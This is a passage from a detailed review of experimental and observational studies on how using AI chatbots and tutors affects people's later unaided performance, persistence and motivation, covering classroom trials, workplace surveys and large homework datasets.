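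One problem asks for the line through (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A student who typed "what is the answer?" to the plain chatbot would usually get an equation. The tutor would ask what she had tried and, if she hadn't started, what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If she said the slope was 2, it would warn her that she needed to rearrange the equation first. (The slope is 2/3.)

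The scores below are out of 100. Those for the two AI groups come from adding the estimated effects to the control group's averages.

| | No AI | Plain chatbot | Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 28 | 42 | 65 |
| Exam score, without AI | 32 | 27 | 32 |
| Exam difference from no AI (approximate 95% interval) | – | −5 (−10 to −1) | 0 (−3 to +2) |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, relative to the control group. The tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores almost unchanged. The plain chatbot's effect on exam scores is a Cohen's d of about −0.19, nearly the same size as the fall in the solve rate in the second Liu experiment.

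The 17% figure comes from a model that adjusts for students' earlier grades, their teachers and several other things. The gap was 3.5 points, or about 11%, in the simpler comparison of averages that the researchers had registered in advance. In that comparison, the tutor group also scored 2.8 points higher on the exam than the plain chatbot group (P = 0.019).

The main analysis excludes students who never completed a survey, which some of the others filled in after the sessions had begun. Excluding students after randomisation undermined the first Liu experiment, but it does not create the result here. When Bastani and colleagues included those students, the plain chatbot group scored 6.9 points below the controls, a larger gap than in the main analysis, and the tutor group still matched the controls.

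So the tutor avoided the harm, but its students learned no more than those with a textbook, despite scoring more than twice as well in practice. The Hechinger Report describes this outcome as common and says that tutors built to withhold answers have not consistently beaten learning without AI. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports some hints of a benefit. In its trial of mathematics practice, AI help after a mistake made the next attempt more likely to be right. Students did best on a delayed test when the AI was combined with a system that had them aim for three correct answers in a row. Those gains were only marginally significant and were mostly on material the students had practised.

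### Was it the withheld answers?

Unlike the plain chatbot, the tutor withheld the answers from students and had the correct answers to begin with. When Bastani and colleagues asked the plain chatbot "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was correct only 51% of the time. Students who used it may have done badly on the exam because they learned wrong methods from it.

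The researchers checked this by comparing problems. On problems where the plain chatbot made more errors of logic, students who used it had much lower practice scores, so they had probably been copying. If they had absorbed the wrong method, they should also have done worse on the matching exam problems, but they did not do clearly worse. Their messages also suggest copying. In each session, between half and two thirds of students' opening messages to the plain chatbot either asked for the answer or just repeated the question. By the fourth session, students most often opened with the tutor by giving an attempted answer for it to check.

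Copying therefore seems the better explanation, though giving both chatbots the solutions would have made the trial a better test. A plain chatbot today would get nearly all of these problems right, so it would rarely show students wrong methods. But students would also have more reason to copy its answers, especially if practice scores counted toward their grades, as they did in this trial.

### What the students believed, and whether they gave up

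After each exam, the students rated how much they had learned and how well they had done. Those who had used the plain chatbot scored lower than the controls but did not rate themselves lower. Those who had used the tutor rated their performance higher than the controls rated theirs, although they had not done better.

This fits poorly with Liu and colleagues' second proposed mechanism, in which people who rely on AI have less reason to believe they can succeed alone. If anything, these students were too confident. When asked how much exam time they would trade for AI help, both AI groups also offered two to four minutes more than the controls did.

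Bastani and colleagues did not record skipped problems. Their closest measure of persistence was the students' own estimate of how long they spent on the exam. The plain chatbot group reported spending about 0.1 minutes less than the controls (95% interval from 1.7 minutes less to 1.5 minutes more), and the tutor group reported about one minute more. Students who lost the plain chatbot scored worse but showed no sign of stopping sooner, which looks more like a loss of learning than of willingness to try.

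The measure is crude because students chose from five-minute ranges, and a student who has given up on a problem may still sit in front of it. The exam also counted toward students' grades, unlike the test in the Liu study, so they had more reason to keep trying.

### Making people start before the AI writes

An assistant can also withhold its full help until the user has done some of the work. In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), Su, Rimell and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind with 398 people, who each wrote a short essay on the four-day working week from four source summaries. One group had no AI, and a second had a standard chatbot that would write text from the start.

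The third group used a system called Engage-to-Unlock. Its Teach-me mode, available from the start, would discuss the essay but not write any of it. Its Tell-me mode, which wrote text, unlocked once the draft contained a position and at least one argument for it. For example, someone might write that a four-day week would reduce burnout and add a reason from one of the sources. Software judged whether the draft qualified, and a circle on the screen showed the writer's progress. Each person in a fourth group got Tell-me after the same delay as someone in the third group, however much they had written.

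Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources, half of which contained an error. They had the sources but no AI.

| | No AI | Standard chatbot | Engage-to-Unlock | Unlock on a timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes judging passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Messages to the AI | – | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of essay copied from the AI | – | 47% | 27% | 25% |

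People using Engage-to-Unlock spent longer on the essay, talked to the AI more and copied less from it than people using the standard chatbot. They also rated the writing as taking more effort (5.15 out of 7, against 4.47). Su and colleagues assigned the first three groups at random, so the system caused these differences. Comparisons with the timer group are weaker, because it was recruited later and a software fault kept 14 of its 94 members from getting Tell-me when they should have.

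The later task is harder to interpret. The Engage-to-Unlock group judged the passages almost five minutes faster than the standard chatbot group, and accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups. When Engage-to-Unlock users caught an error, they identified its type correctly 90% of the time, against 78% for standard chatbot users. But they caught and correctly classified only 44% of all flawed passages, against 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

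Su and colleagues suggest that people who thought about the topic early had less to work out later. That doesn't explain why the group without AI, who had done all their own thinking, still took 21 minutes. Participants may instead have had a rough limit on how long they would work for a fixed $30. The Engage-to-Unlock and standard chatbot groups both spent about 45 minutes in total, so people who spent more of that time on the essay may have hurried through the rest. Spending less time on an unaided task is not clearly a good sign for persistence, although these people did not become less accurate.

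Users noticed the extra effort but did not seem to resent it. Their ratings of frustration, sense of control and satisfaction with the essay did not differ significantly from those of standard chatbot users. They rated the AI's disruption of their writing at 3.17 out of 7, against 3.09 with the standard chatbot. Su and colleagues didn't ask anyone to write a second essay alone, so they cannot say whether the system protects people's ability or willingness to write without AI.

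### When people ask, and how they ask

Two other 2026 studies looked at how people use freely available help. Most of their findings are correlations, though it is tempting to base advice for users on them.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave people puzzles that involved ordering six objects using five clues. (This team is different from the one that studied office tasks.) Participants worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. Each solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents in the middle phase. Each request for help revealed the correct place of one object, and the researchers randomly set its price at 0.1 or 0.18 points. A third group had no help.

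The price was set at random, so differences between these groups can show cause and effect. People made an average of 6.7 requests at the low price and 3.3 at the high one. Between the first and last phases, the number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. We would expect this order if easy help hinders learning. But the researchers used a lenient test that counts a one-sided P below 0.10 as significant. On the usual two-sided test, P would be about 0.14 for the difference in requests and about 0.20 for the difference in improvement between cheap help and none.

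The clearest difference was in speed. In the last phase, people who had received cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, against 92 seconds for those who had received none (P = 0.01). They were just as accurate and did not give up. Each puzzle they solved in that phase earned them 18 cents, which gave them a reason to keep going.

The analysis covers 124 of 150 recruits. Eight of the others were excluded because their account of their AI use didn't match the logs, a check that people with access to AI could fail much more easily than people without it.

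The study's main message is about how long people worked on a puzzle before asking for help, which the researchers did not assign. People who spent more of their time working alone improved more, even allowing for their initial skill. One extra minute alone out of the 20 was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers later. The number of requests for help had no such relationship with improvement. Wu, Belem and colleagues say that this is only an association. Someone who enjoys logic puzzles, for example, will probably both wait longer before asking and learn more from each puzzle.

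In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) studied what people typed to an AI coach. Participants finished a game of Connect Four or Othello with the coach, which knew the best next move, then played similar positions alone. Some told the coach their thinking, such as which move they were considering and how the opponent might block it, while others asked where to play.

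Among the 111 people who played Othello with the coach, those who thought aloud more did better in the later games without it (a correlation of 0.36, on a scale from −1 to 1). Those who asked for moves more often did worse in those games (−0.22), although they had done better while the coach was there (0.38). Li and colleagues found that people's skill before the coaching didn't explain the pattern. They acknowledge that a general tendency to engage with the game could explain it, since nobody told participants how to talk.

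The study's one causal result is that the wording of a message affects the kind of help the AI gives. The researchers took real messages, reworded them, and sent them again with the same board and conversation. The AI was more likely to name a move when a message was reworded to request the next move, and more likely to describe the board when it was reworded to ask about the previous one. The replays can't show whether asking differently would make people better players.

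A comparison group of 100 people played every game without the coach. In the unaided games, people who had used the coach finished with an average of 0.25 more discs out of 64 than the comparison group, a difference that could easily be chance. Even those who had asked for moves most often did not do significantly worse than the comparison group. This is one of several studies in which earlier AI use did no measurable harm.

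### Are tutoring modes only "band-aids"?

Liu and colleagues write that fixes such as a Socratic AI or limits on time spent with chatbots "might help at the margins" but will be only "band-aids", because AI "offers a temptation to offload at scale". A student whose tutor asks her about the slopes of parallel lines can open another tab and get the equation in seconds.

"At the margins" is too pessimistic a description of what tutoring does for people who use it. In the Turkish trial, the safeguards removed nearly all of the measured harm. But those students were kept on the assigned chatbot. Their laptops opened directly to it, the rules prohibited other websites, and a teacher and a staff member watched the room. Su and colleagues blocked copying and pasting between their website and other windows. Neither trial tested the temptation to go elsewhere, which is what worries Liu and colleagues.

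People do seem tempted to use AI for answers. In the second Liu experiment, most of the AI group mainly wanted answers. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), which was not an experiment, found that after ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on homework-style problems they could easily paste into a chatbot.

But people don't always take the full answer when it is one click away. Of the 98 people who unlocked Tell-me in the Engage-to-Unlock group, only 46 sent it a message. Most people in Maier and colleagues' fraction experiment never asked for a full solution either. The default setting probably matters a lot. Su and colleagues' assistant stayed in Teach-me until the user switched, and by then the user had already begun their own argument. Still, paid volunteers with an hour to spend have less reason to switch than students facing a homework deadline.

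Liu and colleagues would prefer developers to build assistants that consider a person's long-term abilities as well as the immediate request. Their objection to tutoring modes applies here too, because if one company's assistant sometimes withheld an answer for the student's own good, she could open another company's. The change would work only if most of the chatbots she could use included it, or if she wanted it.

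A better test of the "band-aids" claim would give students a tutor at home, leave every other chatbot available, and test them weeks later under supervision. None of these trials measured how often people gave up, so they can't show whether hints protect persistence. Researchers could test that by repeating the Liu study with one group that can get only answers and another that can get only hints. If hints removed the whole effect on skipping (d = 0.17), researchers would need about 540 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

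## Experiments in which earlier AI use did no measurable harm

The Othello result could mean that the AI coach did no harm, or that the trial was too small to detect it. Combined, the second and third Liu experiments showed a fall in solve rate with a Cohen's d of −0.24. A trial is evidence against harm of that size if its 95% interval excludes a fall that large. Four more trials found no significant harm to people's unaided work after they had used AI, but only two of them have intervals that exclude such a fall.

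### A reply to the boss

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a realistic office problem. Their boss, for example at a food delivery business, emailed to ask what had gone wrong and how to fix it. The answer was in an attached report with text, a chart and a table. 562 of them had a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that already had the report. They spent about ten minutes on the reply, about as long as the learning phase in the Liu study.

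The AI assistant greatly improved the replies, by 1.24 standard deviations among less-educated people and 0.83 among more-educated people. The two groups were divided by whether they had completed half of a degree or other course after high school. Everyone then answered some questions without AI. In one, the boss, who hadn't read the email yet, asked for the root cause of the problem. Two others were multiple-choice questions about the report.

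Less-educated people who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on these questions than those who hadn't, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.34. For more-educated people the difference was 0.07, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.23. Both intervals exclude a fall as large as 0.24.

But this test was about the problem people had just worked on, so anyone who had read the assistant's diagnosis only had to remember it for a few minutes. Among the less educated participants, 84% of the AI group had identified the root cause in their emails, compared with 50% of the controls. The gain on the test came entirely from the question about the root cause, and there was no effect on the multiple-choice questions. For this reason, Cruces and colleagues avoid the word "learning" and say that some of the gain carried over.

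Given that head start, surprisingly little carried over. Many people probably didn't take in what they sent, since 64% of those who used the assistant pasted its text in full. Among people who asked it for help with most of the task, those who took longer than the median time scored 0.73 on the later questions, while those who were quicker scored 0.07, although their emails were just as good. On this scale, zero is the average for less-educated controls, and all controls averaged about 0.16. People chose how long to spend, so this comparison can't show that rushing caused the lower scores.

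Similar shares of the two groups didn't finish the experiment (36% with AI and 34% without), so uneven dropout, the flaw in the first Liu experiment, is not a serious concern here. Cruces and colleagues suspect that about 13% of the control group used an outside chatbot, which would make any effect of AI, good or bad, look smaller than it was.

### Learning a new topic under supervision

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) used new questions and tested people again later. In computer rooms at Middlebury College, 211 students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay on it. In each time slot, students in one room could use AI and had ChatGPT open and logged in, while students in the other could use Google and Wikipedia but not AI. Two supervisors watched each room.

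The students then took a five-question test with no outside help. About a week later they came back for ten more questions and a second essay, again without help. They had not known about this second round, and none said they had studied for it.

| Unaided work | No AI | AI allowed | Difference in standard deviations (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the same day | 56% | 64% | 0.28 (0.04 to 0.53) |
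| Test a week later | 50% | 54% | 0.21 (−0.01 to 0.44) |
| Essay a week later, out of 10 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 0.24 (−0.03 to 0.51) |

All three intervals exclude harm as large as the Liu study found. The evidence for a lasting benefit is weaker, because both intervals from the second session barely include zero.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of such trials, reports that most of the gain remained after a week. In standard deviations, the gain fell from 0.28 to 0.21, so three quarters of it remained. In percentage points, it fell from 7.2 to 3.9, so only a little over half remained. The two measures differ because scores were less spread out on the second test, probably because luck matters less over ten questions than over five. The trial is too small to show that the gain shrank at all (P = 0.32).

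Cheating may have inflated the first day's result. About 11% of the AI group later admitted using forbidden help on that test, compared with 1% of the controls. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for around a fifth of the gain. Leaving out everyone who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 standard deviations, but this again removes different shares of the two groups after randomisation. Cheating is less of a concern in the second session, where neither supervisors nor students reported any.

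The students' estimates of their scores also bear on Liu and colleagues' idea that people who rely on AI lose confidence in their ability. After the second test, students who had been allowed AI thought they had got 37% of the questions right, and the controls thought 38%. Both groups had actually got about half right. As in Maier and colleagues' experiment on fractions, earlier access to AI hardly changed how people rated their own unaided work.

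### Two null results that leave room for harm

In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024), Fan, Tang and colleagues asked 117 university students to write an essay in English, their second language, about education in 2035. (Aysa Fan, who wrote the review, was not part of this team.) The students spent up to two hours reading and writing, then an hour revising. During the revision, 35 of them could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to give advice rather than write the essay. The others had a human writing expert, automatic checking tools, or no extra help.

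Students who used ChatGPT improved their essays by 3.6 points out of 25, compared with 1.6 for students with no help. Within a day, everyone took a test on the subject of the reading and another on a related subject, AI in healthcare. Both groups averaged 78% on the healthcare test. But with about 30 people in each group, the interval for the effect size d runs from −0.53 to 0.49, so the trial could easily have missed harm twice as large as in the Liu study.

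The result for intrinsic motivation is more informative. Students with ChatGPT rated their interest and enjoyment at 3.51 out of 5, compared with 3.29 for students with no help (d = 0.34, interval −0.17 to 0.84), so a large fall in interest is unlikely. But the ChatGPT group rated only a task they did with ChatGPT. In Wu and colleagues' office experiments, interest dropped when people went back to working alone, and this trial did not measure interest at that point.

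This trial found no significant difference in motivation between any of the groups, and interest was slightly higher with ChatGPT than with no help. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, a commentary by Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), cites the trial for the claim that handing planning and checking to AI "can also stunt intrinsic motivation", but these results don't support it.

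The "laziness" in the title is also less well supported than it sounds. Fan and colleagues use "metacognitive" for thinking about one's own work, such as planning it and checking progress, which they inferred from clicks and keystrokes. Fan's review reports that students with ChatGPT monitored themselves less, but their counts of monitoring and planning did not differ significantly from those of students with no help. These students also went back to the instructions and marking criteria more often.

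The main evidence for laziness is the order in which students did things. Students with ChatGPT tended to go back and forth between writing and the chatbot, while the others moved more between writing, reading and the instructions. Fan and colleagues also report that students with the checking tools evaluated their work more. But they counted opening those tools after writing as evaluation, and classified asking ChatGPT a question as "other", even if the student was asking whether a paragraph met the criteria.

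The second null result comes from *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026), a study in a course on mathematical proof at Carnegie Mellon University. After the first midterm exam, 75 randomly chosen students got access to an AI system, while 78 others had to wait until after the second. The system had a chatbot, instructed to give hints rather than full proofs, and a page that commented on proofs students had already written.

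Students with early access scored 2.6 points higher on homework. On the second midterm, taken without AI, they scored 2.5 points lower than the others after adjusting for the first midterm (95% interval from 5.6 points lower to 0.7 points higher). If scores varied about as much as on the first midterm, this difference is a d of about −0.20, the same as the fall in solve rate in the second Liu experiment. The difference isn't statistically significant (P = 0.12), but this result isn't evidence that the AI was harmless.

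The trial was also a weak test of AI against no AI. Sixteen of the 75 students with early access never used the system. The course also let everyone use other resources for homework, so a student in the later group could have pasted every problem into ChatGPT.

Chen and colleagues recommend against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor. Their main reason is a correlation from later in the course, when every student had access to the chatbot. For every 100 extra messages a student sent, the next exam score was about 3 points lower. The researchers adjusted for earlier scores and confidence, but a student who is falling behind for other reasons would also send more messages.

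### Why the results differ

The email and Middlebury experiments contradict the Liu study's result, but the essay and proof trials don't, because their intervals include it.

| | Work done with AI | Unaided test | Delay | Reward for good unaided work | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu study | fractions or reading questions | three similar problems | none | none | none, online |
| Cruces and colleagues | reply to a work email | questions on the same email and report | none | up to about $18, shared with the main task | none, online |
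| Contractor and Reyes | learning a topic, writing an essay | new questions and an essay on the topic | none, then a week | tickets for $100 prizes | two supervisors per room |
| Fan and colleagues | revising an essay | knowledge tests | up to a day | none reported | lab session |
| Chen and colleagues | proof homework | course exam | until the next midterm | course grade | exam rules |

Neither delay nor supervision explains why the studies disagree. Both experiments found no harm even though they tested people on the same day, when any annoyance at losing the AI should have been strongest. The email experiment was as unsupervised as the Liu study, while Bastani and colleagues found harm from a plain chatbot in a closely supervised classroom.

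Rewards may explain part of the difference in results. The top payment in the Argentine experiment was worth more than 15 hours' work at the minimum wage, whereas participants in the Liu study lost nothing by skipping. But the exam in Bastani and colleagues' trial counted toward grades, and students who had used the plain chatbot still did worse on it.

Differences in how people used the AI may also explain the different results. In the second Liu experiment, the instructions invited people to get answers from the AI, and that was mainly what most of the AI group wanted. Students at Middlebury were told to study as usual. Of the roughly 75 who used ChatGPT, 46 used it only for things like explanations and feedback, and 7 only had it do the work for them. Those 7 scored 0.24 standard deviations below the controls a week later, but they are too few for that difference to mean much. The email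 experiment counts against this explanation, because most people there pasted in the AI's text and it did them no measurable harm.

The most likely reason is that the AI in these two experiments could give people what they needed for the later test, which it mostly couldn't do in the Liu study. There, a copied answer to one fraction problem was little help with the next, and an explanation of two texts about asteroids was no help with two texts about bus lanes. In the email experiment, the assistant's diagnosis was the answer to the main question. At Middlebury, a good explanation of how CRISPR cuts DNA would help with almost any question on the subject. Students there who were allowed to use AI also spent a smaller share of their time writing and more of it reading and searching.

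This also fits the lower exam scores in Bastani and colleagues' trial, where students were practising mathematics, and the direction of the result in the proof course. But it doesn't fit all the results in Fan's review. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library, which is also new material, and those who used AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz than those who didn't. In a trial by Barcaui, 120 people studied with or without a chatbot, and the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

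Fan argues that results depend on how much of the thinking people still do themselves. That would explain these exceptions, but researchers have randomly assigned only the kind of help people get, not how much thinking they do with it. In the software experiment and at Middlebury, people chose how to use the AI.

The Liu study may also be less typical than its publicity suggests. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other randomised experiments in which students used AI and later took a test without it. On average, using AI raised the unaided scores by 0.19 standard deviations (interval 0.08 to 0.29). They left out experiments on general online participants like those in the Liu study. They also note that many of the field's experiments test systems built for teaching, so the average may overstate the benefit of an ordinary chatbot.

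### Did anyone give up sooner?

None of the four trials reports how often people gave up on the unaided work, so they are much weaker evidence about persistence than about performance. At Middlebury, a waiting page kept students from leaving early, so they gained little by rushing through the tests, unlike participants in the Liu study.

A few other measures give some indication of effort. In the second session at Middlebury, students had 20 minutes to write an essay without AI, and could have saved effort by writing less. Those who had been allowed AI the week before wrote essays about as long as the controls' (0.04 standard deviations longer, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.27) and used more evidence and examples. In the AI group, 96% came back for that session, compared with 98% of the controls, although students had $45 to gain by returning.

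The cheating on the first test is the only sign of possible harm. Students who had just used ChatGPT were more likely to look for help when told to work alone, which could reflect the kind of reluctance Liu and colleagues describe. ChatGPT may also have still been open in another tab, where it made answers easier to find than Google did for the control group. The difference was gone a week later, when nobody in either group reported cheating.

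## Study time and motivation over months of AI use

Most of the experiments so far gave people AI for between ten minutes and a few weeks. Outside experiments, students and office workers have had chatbots for years and decide for themselves when to use them. Researchers can't assign this everyday use at random, so they need another fair comparison.

### Problems that fit in a chat window

More than four million students a year use ALEKS, an online mathematics program from the publisher McGraw Hill. Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million records of students practising on it between 2015 and 2025. The records don't show who used AI, so the researchers compared two kinds of problem. A word problem, such as one about mixing two solutions, is plain text that a student can paste into a chatbot. It is much harder to use a chatbot for a graph problem, because the student has to read a plot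 and move parts of it on the screen.

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, students' time on word problems fell a little further each quarter, while their time on graph problems stayed about the same. If students had become quicker at mathematics, or less patient with all of it, their time on both kinds of problem should have fallen.

The researchers also used response times from a placement test that more than 400 American colleges give new students to decide which mathematics course they can take. Some students take it at a supervised test centre and others unsupervised.

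| | Change in time on word problems relative to graph problems, after eleven quarters | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Practice, Grade 5 | −1% | −9% to +7% |
| Practice, middle school | −9% | −15% to −3% |
| Practice, high school | −31% | −37% to −25% |
| Practice, college | −27% | −34% to −19% |
| Placement test, unsupervised | −12% | −16% to −7% |
| Placement test, supervised | 0% | about −3% to +3% |

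A word problem that used to take a college student ten minutes would now take a little over seven. Before ChatGPT, older students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems, so the drop didn't continue an earlier trend.

AI is the most plausible explanation for the drop in effort, because the drop affects only problems that students can paste into an AI tool and disappears when someone is watching. But students putting in less effort while AI is available doesn't necessarily mean they have lost interest in mathematics.

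The supervised test is more relevant to persistence. If months of AI use had made students quicker to give up on word problems, they should have spent less time on them at the test centre. They didn't, but this is only mild evidence. A loss of patience with every kind of problem wouldn't show up in a comparison between two kinds. Some students may also have given up sooner while others took longer because they knew less than earlier students did. And a placement test can affect how long a degree takes, so students have a strong reason to keep trying, unlike the participants in the Liu study.

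### Did they know less afterwards?

To measure later knowledge, Rismanchian and colleagues used an extra, randomly chosen question that the placement test gives each student. When students were supervised, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% over the eleven quarters, relative to graph problems (95% interval 2% to 44%, P = 0.037). If students used to get 60% of these questions right, this drop would lower that to about 53%. Without supervision, the odds rose by 85%.

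The evidence for this fall is much thinner than the evidence on study time, since it comes from 6,698 answers to 66 questions. The result also depends on assuming that the effect grew steadily. If the researchers instead assume a single drop when ChatGPT appeared, the estimated fall is 18% and no longer statistically significant (P ≈ 0.06).

Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could make scores fall when the test was supervised and rise when it wasn't. But the two changes could have different causes. Students using AI during the unsupervised test would explain the rise, while something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, might explain the fall. The researchers also measured practice times in a different group of students from the one that took the placement test, so nobody can check whether the students who rushed their practice later did badly.

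Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, though their finding that students are bypassing the company's exercises does little to promote its products. Rismanchian said in FutureEd's *From the Field* that the same thing "might be going on in writing, science, everything".

### Better homework and worse exams

A study of nine school subjects in China supports that worry. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county for up to two and a half years. In June 2025, the students reported when they had first used generative AI, and about 80% had done so by then. The local education bureau supplied their exam scores, their homework scores, and the times they opened and submitted each assignment.

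The researchers compared students who started using AI in different months with students who never used it. For a girl who started in October 2024, they took the change in her scores from September onwards and subtracted the change among the never-users over the same months. This removes any fixed difference between her and them, such as her being better at school. It assumes that her scores would otherwise have moved in parallel with theirs, as they had before she started.

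Six to ten months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher than they would otherwise have been, and the average assignment took about 45 minutes instead of 64. Their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. The losses were largest in social sciences (27%) and smallest in Chinese (9%).

This effect equals 1.4 standard deviations of students' average scores, or 0.84 in mathematics alone. The fall in solve rate in the second and third Liu experiments was 0.24 standard deviations. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes calls the effect "extraordinarily large" for education research and compares it with a gain of 0.31 standard deviations from a leading trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria.

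Demombynes also suggests that something other than AI could explain part of the effect. In some parts of China, many parents leave their children behind to work elsewhere, and those children's grades drop. If some of them also turned to AI when their parents left, the drop would look like an effect of AI. Strömberg and colleagues reply that students who don't use AI hardly ever have falls of 20% within six months. They found only five who did. Such shocks are therefore very unlikely to explain most of the effect, but they could have added to it.

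### Lost practice or lost willingness?

The exam losses were small in the first month and took about six months to build up. Missed practice would produce this pattern, because each month's exam covers more material that the student never worked through. A brief reaction to losing an assistant, like the annoyance that may have affected people in the Liu study, wouldn't grow this way. Students may also have needed a few months to learn how to hand their homework to AI.

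Entrance exam results for high school and college also suggest that students who used AI learned less. Those who had used it for at least two years scored 24% lower on the high school exam and 18% lower on the college exam. Few students would have been too unmotivated to try, because these exams largely decide where they go next. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the monthly exams. Students take each entrance exam only once, so the researchers couldn't check whether AI users' scores had previously been moving in parallel with other students' scores.

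Still, missing homework practice may not account for the whole loss, because the time students saved on homework was only 5% to 6% of their weekly study time, including lessons. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that these students probably also used AI for smaller assignments, and learned less in class because they had practised less. The students may also have been making less effort at school generally, either because of AI or for reasons that had led them to use it. The researchers didn't ask students how interested they were or how hard they tried, so they can't tell these explanations apart.

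About 81% of students who had used AI for more than five months finished their homework in under 50 minutes on average, faster than almost anyone without AI. Those who still spent 50 to 65 minutes scored about as well on exams as students who spent that long without AI. The essay *the 50 percent problem* criticises The Economist for concluding from this that AI can help those who "use the technology intelligently". It rightly points out that the highest scores in this comparison come from very few students. Strömberg told the essay's author that only four students spent over 65 minutes on homework after more than five months of AI use.

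But the comparison between 50 and 65 minutes doesn't depend on those few. It suggests that students who keep doing the work keep learning, although they chose to keep doing it and may differ in other ways. Strömberg and colleagues doubt that stronger intrinsic motivation is the reason, because these students' earlier exam scores were no better than the others'. However, exam scores are a poor measure of interest, and students who enjoyed the work would have had less reason to let AI do it.

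### Interest in work, one month apart

*Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout* (Wang and Li, 2026) did ask about interest. It surveyed employees in four parts of China who used AI at work, twice, a month apart. The analysis covers 313 people, who rated statements such as "I use AI to accomplish most of my job functions" and "Because I enjoy the work itself". They also answered 15 questions about burnout, which combines exhaustion, cynicism and a feeling of being ineffective.

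Suppose two employees are equally interested in their work and equally burned out, but one uses AI one standard deviation more than the other. Wang and Li's model predicts that a month later, her interest will be 0.11 standard deviations lower than the other employee's (95% interval 0.02 to 0.20), or about half a point on a scale from 4 to 28. It also predicts that her burnout score will be 0.11 standard deviations higher. Adding AI use to the model explained only about 1% more of the variation in later burnout.

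The link with interest appears only after these adjustments. Without them, the correlation between AI use and interest a month later was −0.07, which could easily be chance. In the first survey, people who used AI more were slightly more interested in their work (a correlation of 0.12). A month later that difference had gone, and this counts in the model as a decline linked to AI use.

Measuring AI use first does not show that it caused the decline. For example, a company might announce a reorganisation in March, telling staff to use AI wherever possible and hinting at job cuts. In the March survey, its employees report heavy AI use. By April, worry about their jobs has made them enjoy their work less. Their AI use predicts this loss of interest, but their interest would have fallen just as much if they hadn't used AI. Adjusting for how interested they were in March doesn't help, because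 the reorganisation hadn't affected their interest yet.

The influence could also run the other way. In Wang and Li's main analysis, people who were more burned out at first used AI more a month later, perhaps because they had less energy to do the work themselves. This link was not significant in a second version of the analysis. With only two surveys, the researchers also can't separate lasting differences between people from changes within one person. Someone who has always disliked her job and looked for shortcuts could contribute to the pattern without AI having changed her.

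### A large average from very mixed studies

Research on students has mostly found higher motivation among those who learn with AI. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined 56 results from 42 studies with 6,059 participants. Each study used questionnaires to compare the motivation of students who learned with generative AI with that of students who covered similar material without it. On average, the AI groups reported motivation 0.76 standard deviations higher (95% interval 0.57 to 0.96). For intrinsic motivation alone, the average difference was 0.55 standard deviations.

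That interval describes the average effect, and individual studies varied widely. Fang and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new setting could be anywhere from −0.69 to 2.22. If effects follow a bell curve, AI would lower motivation in about one setting in seven. In one ten-week study they cite, students who learned English with ChatGPT reported less motivation than the control group.

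A few extreme results also seem to raise the average. Of the 56 results, 47 included how long the teaching lasted, and the averages for short, medium and long courses were 0.52, 0.64 and 0.46. All three are below the overall average of 0.76, so the other nine results must be far higher, averaging roughly 1.9 if every result counts about equally. At that level, a typical student in the AI groups would report more motivation than about 97% of the control group, which is hard to believe of any teaching method. Without those nine results, the overall average would be closer to 0.55.

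Fang and colleagues rated the quality of the studies at 18 to 23 points out of 24, but two problems remain despite those high marks:

- Some of the studies compared existing classes instead of assigning students at random, and the analysis uses only motivation at the end of the course. If a teacher tried AI with the keener of two classes, that class's head start would count as an effect of AI.
- Small studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. A test for this narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.057), which Fang and colleagues read as no clear evidence of a problem.

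The benefit was not clearly smaller in courses lasting more than eight weeks, so excitement about a new tool alone doesn't seem to explain it. Reported motivation probably does increase on average, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

### Motivation with the AI and without it

Students could be more motivated in these courses and still be less motivated once the AI is gone. Fang and colleagues didn't require studies to remove the AI before students filled in the questionnaire, so many students probably still had it when they rated their course.

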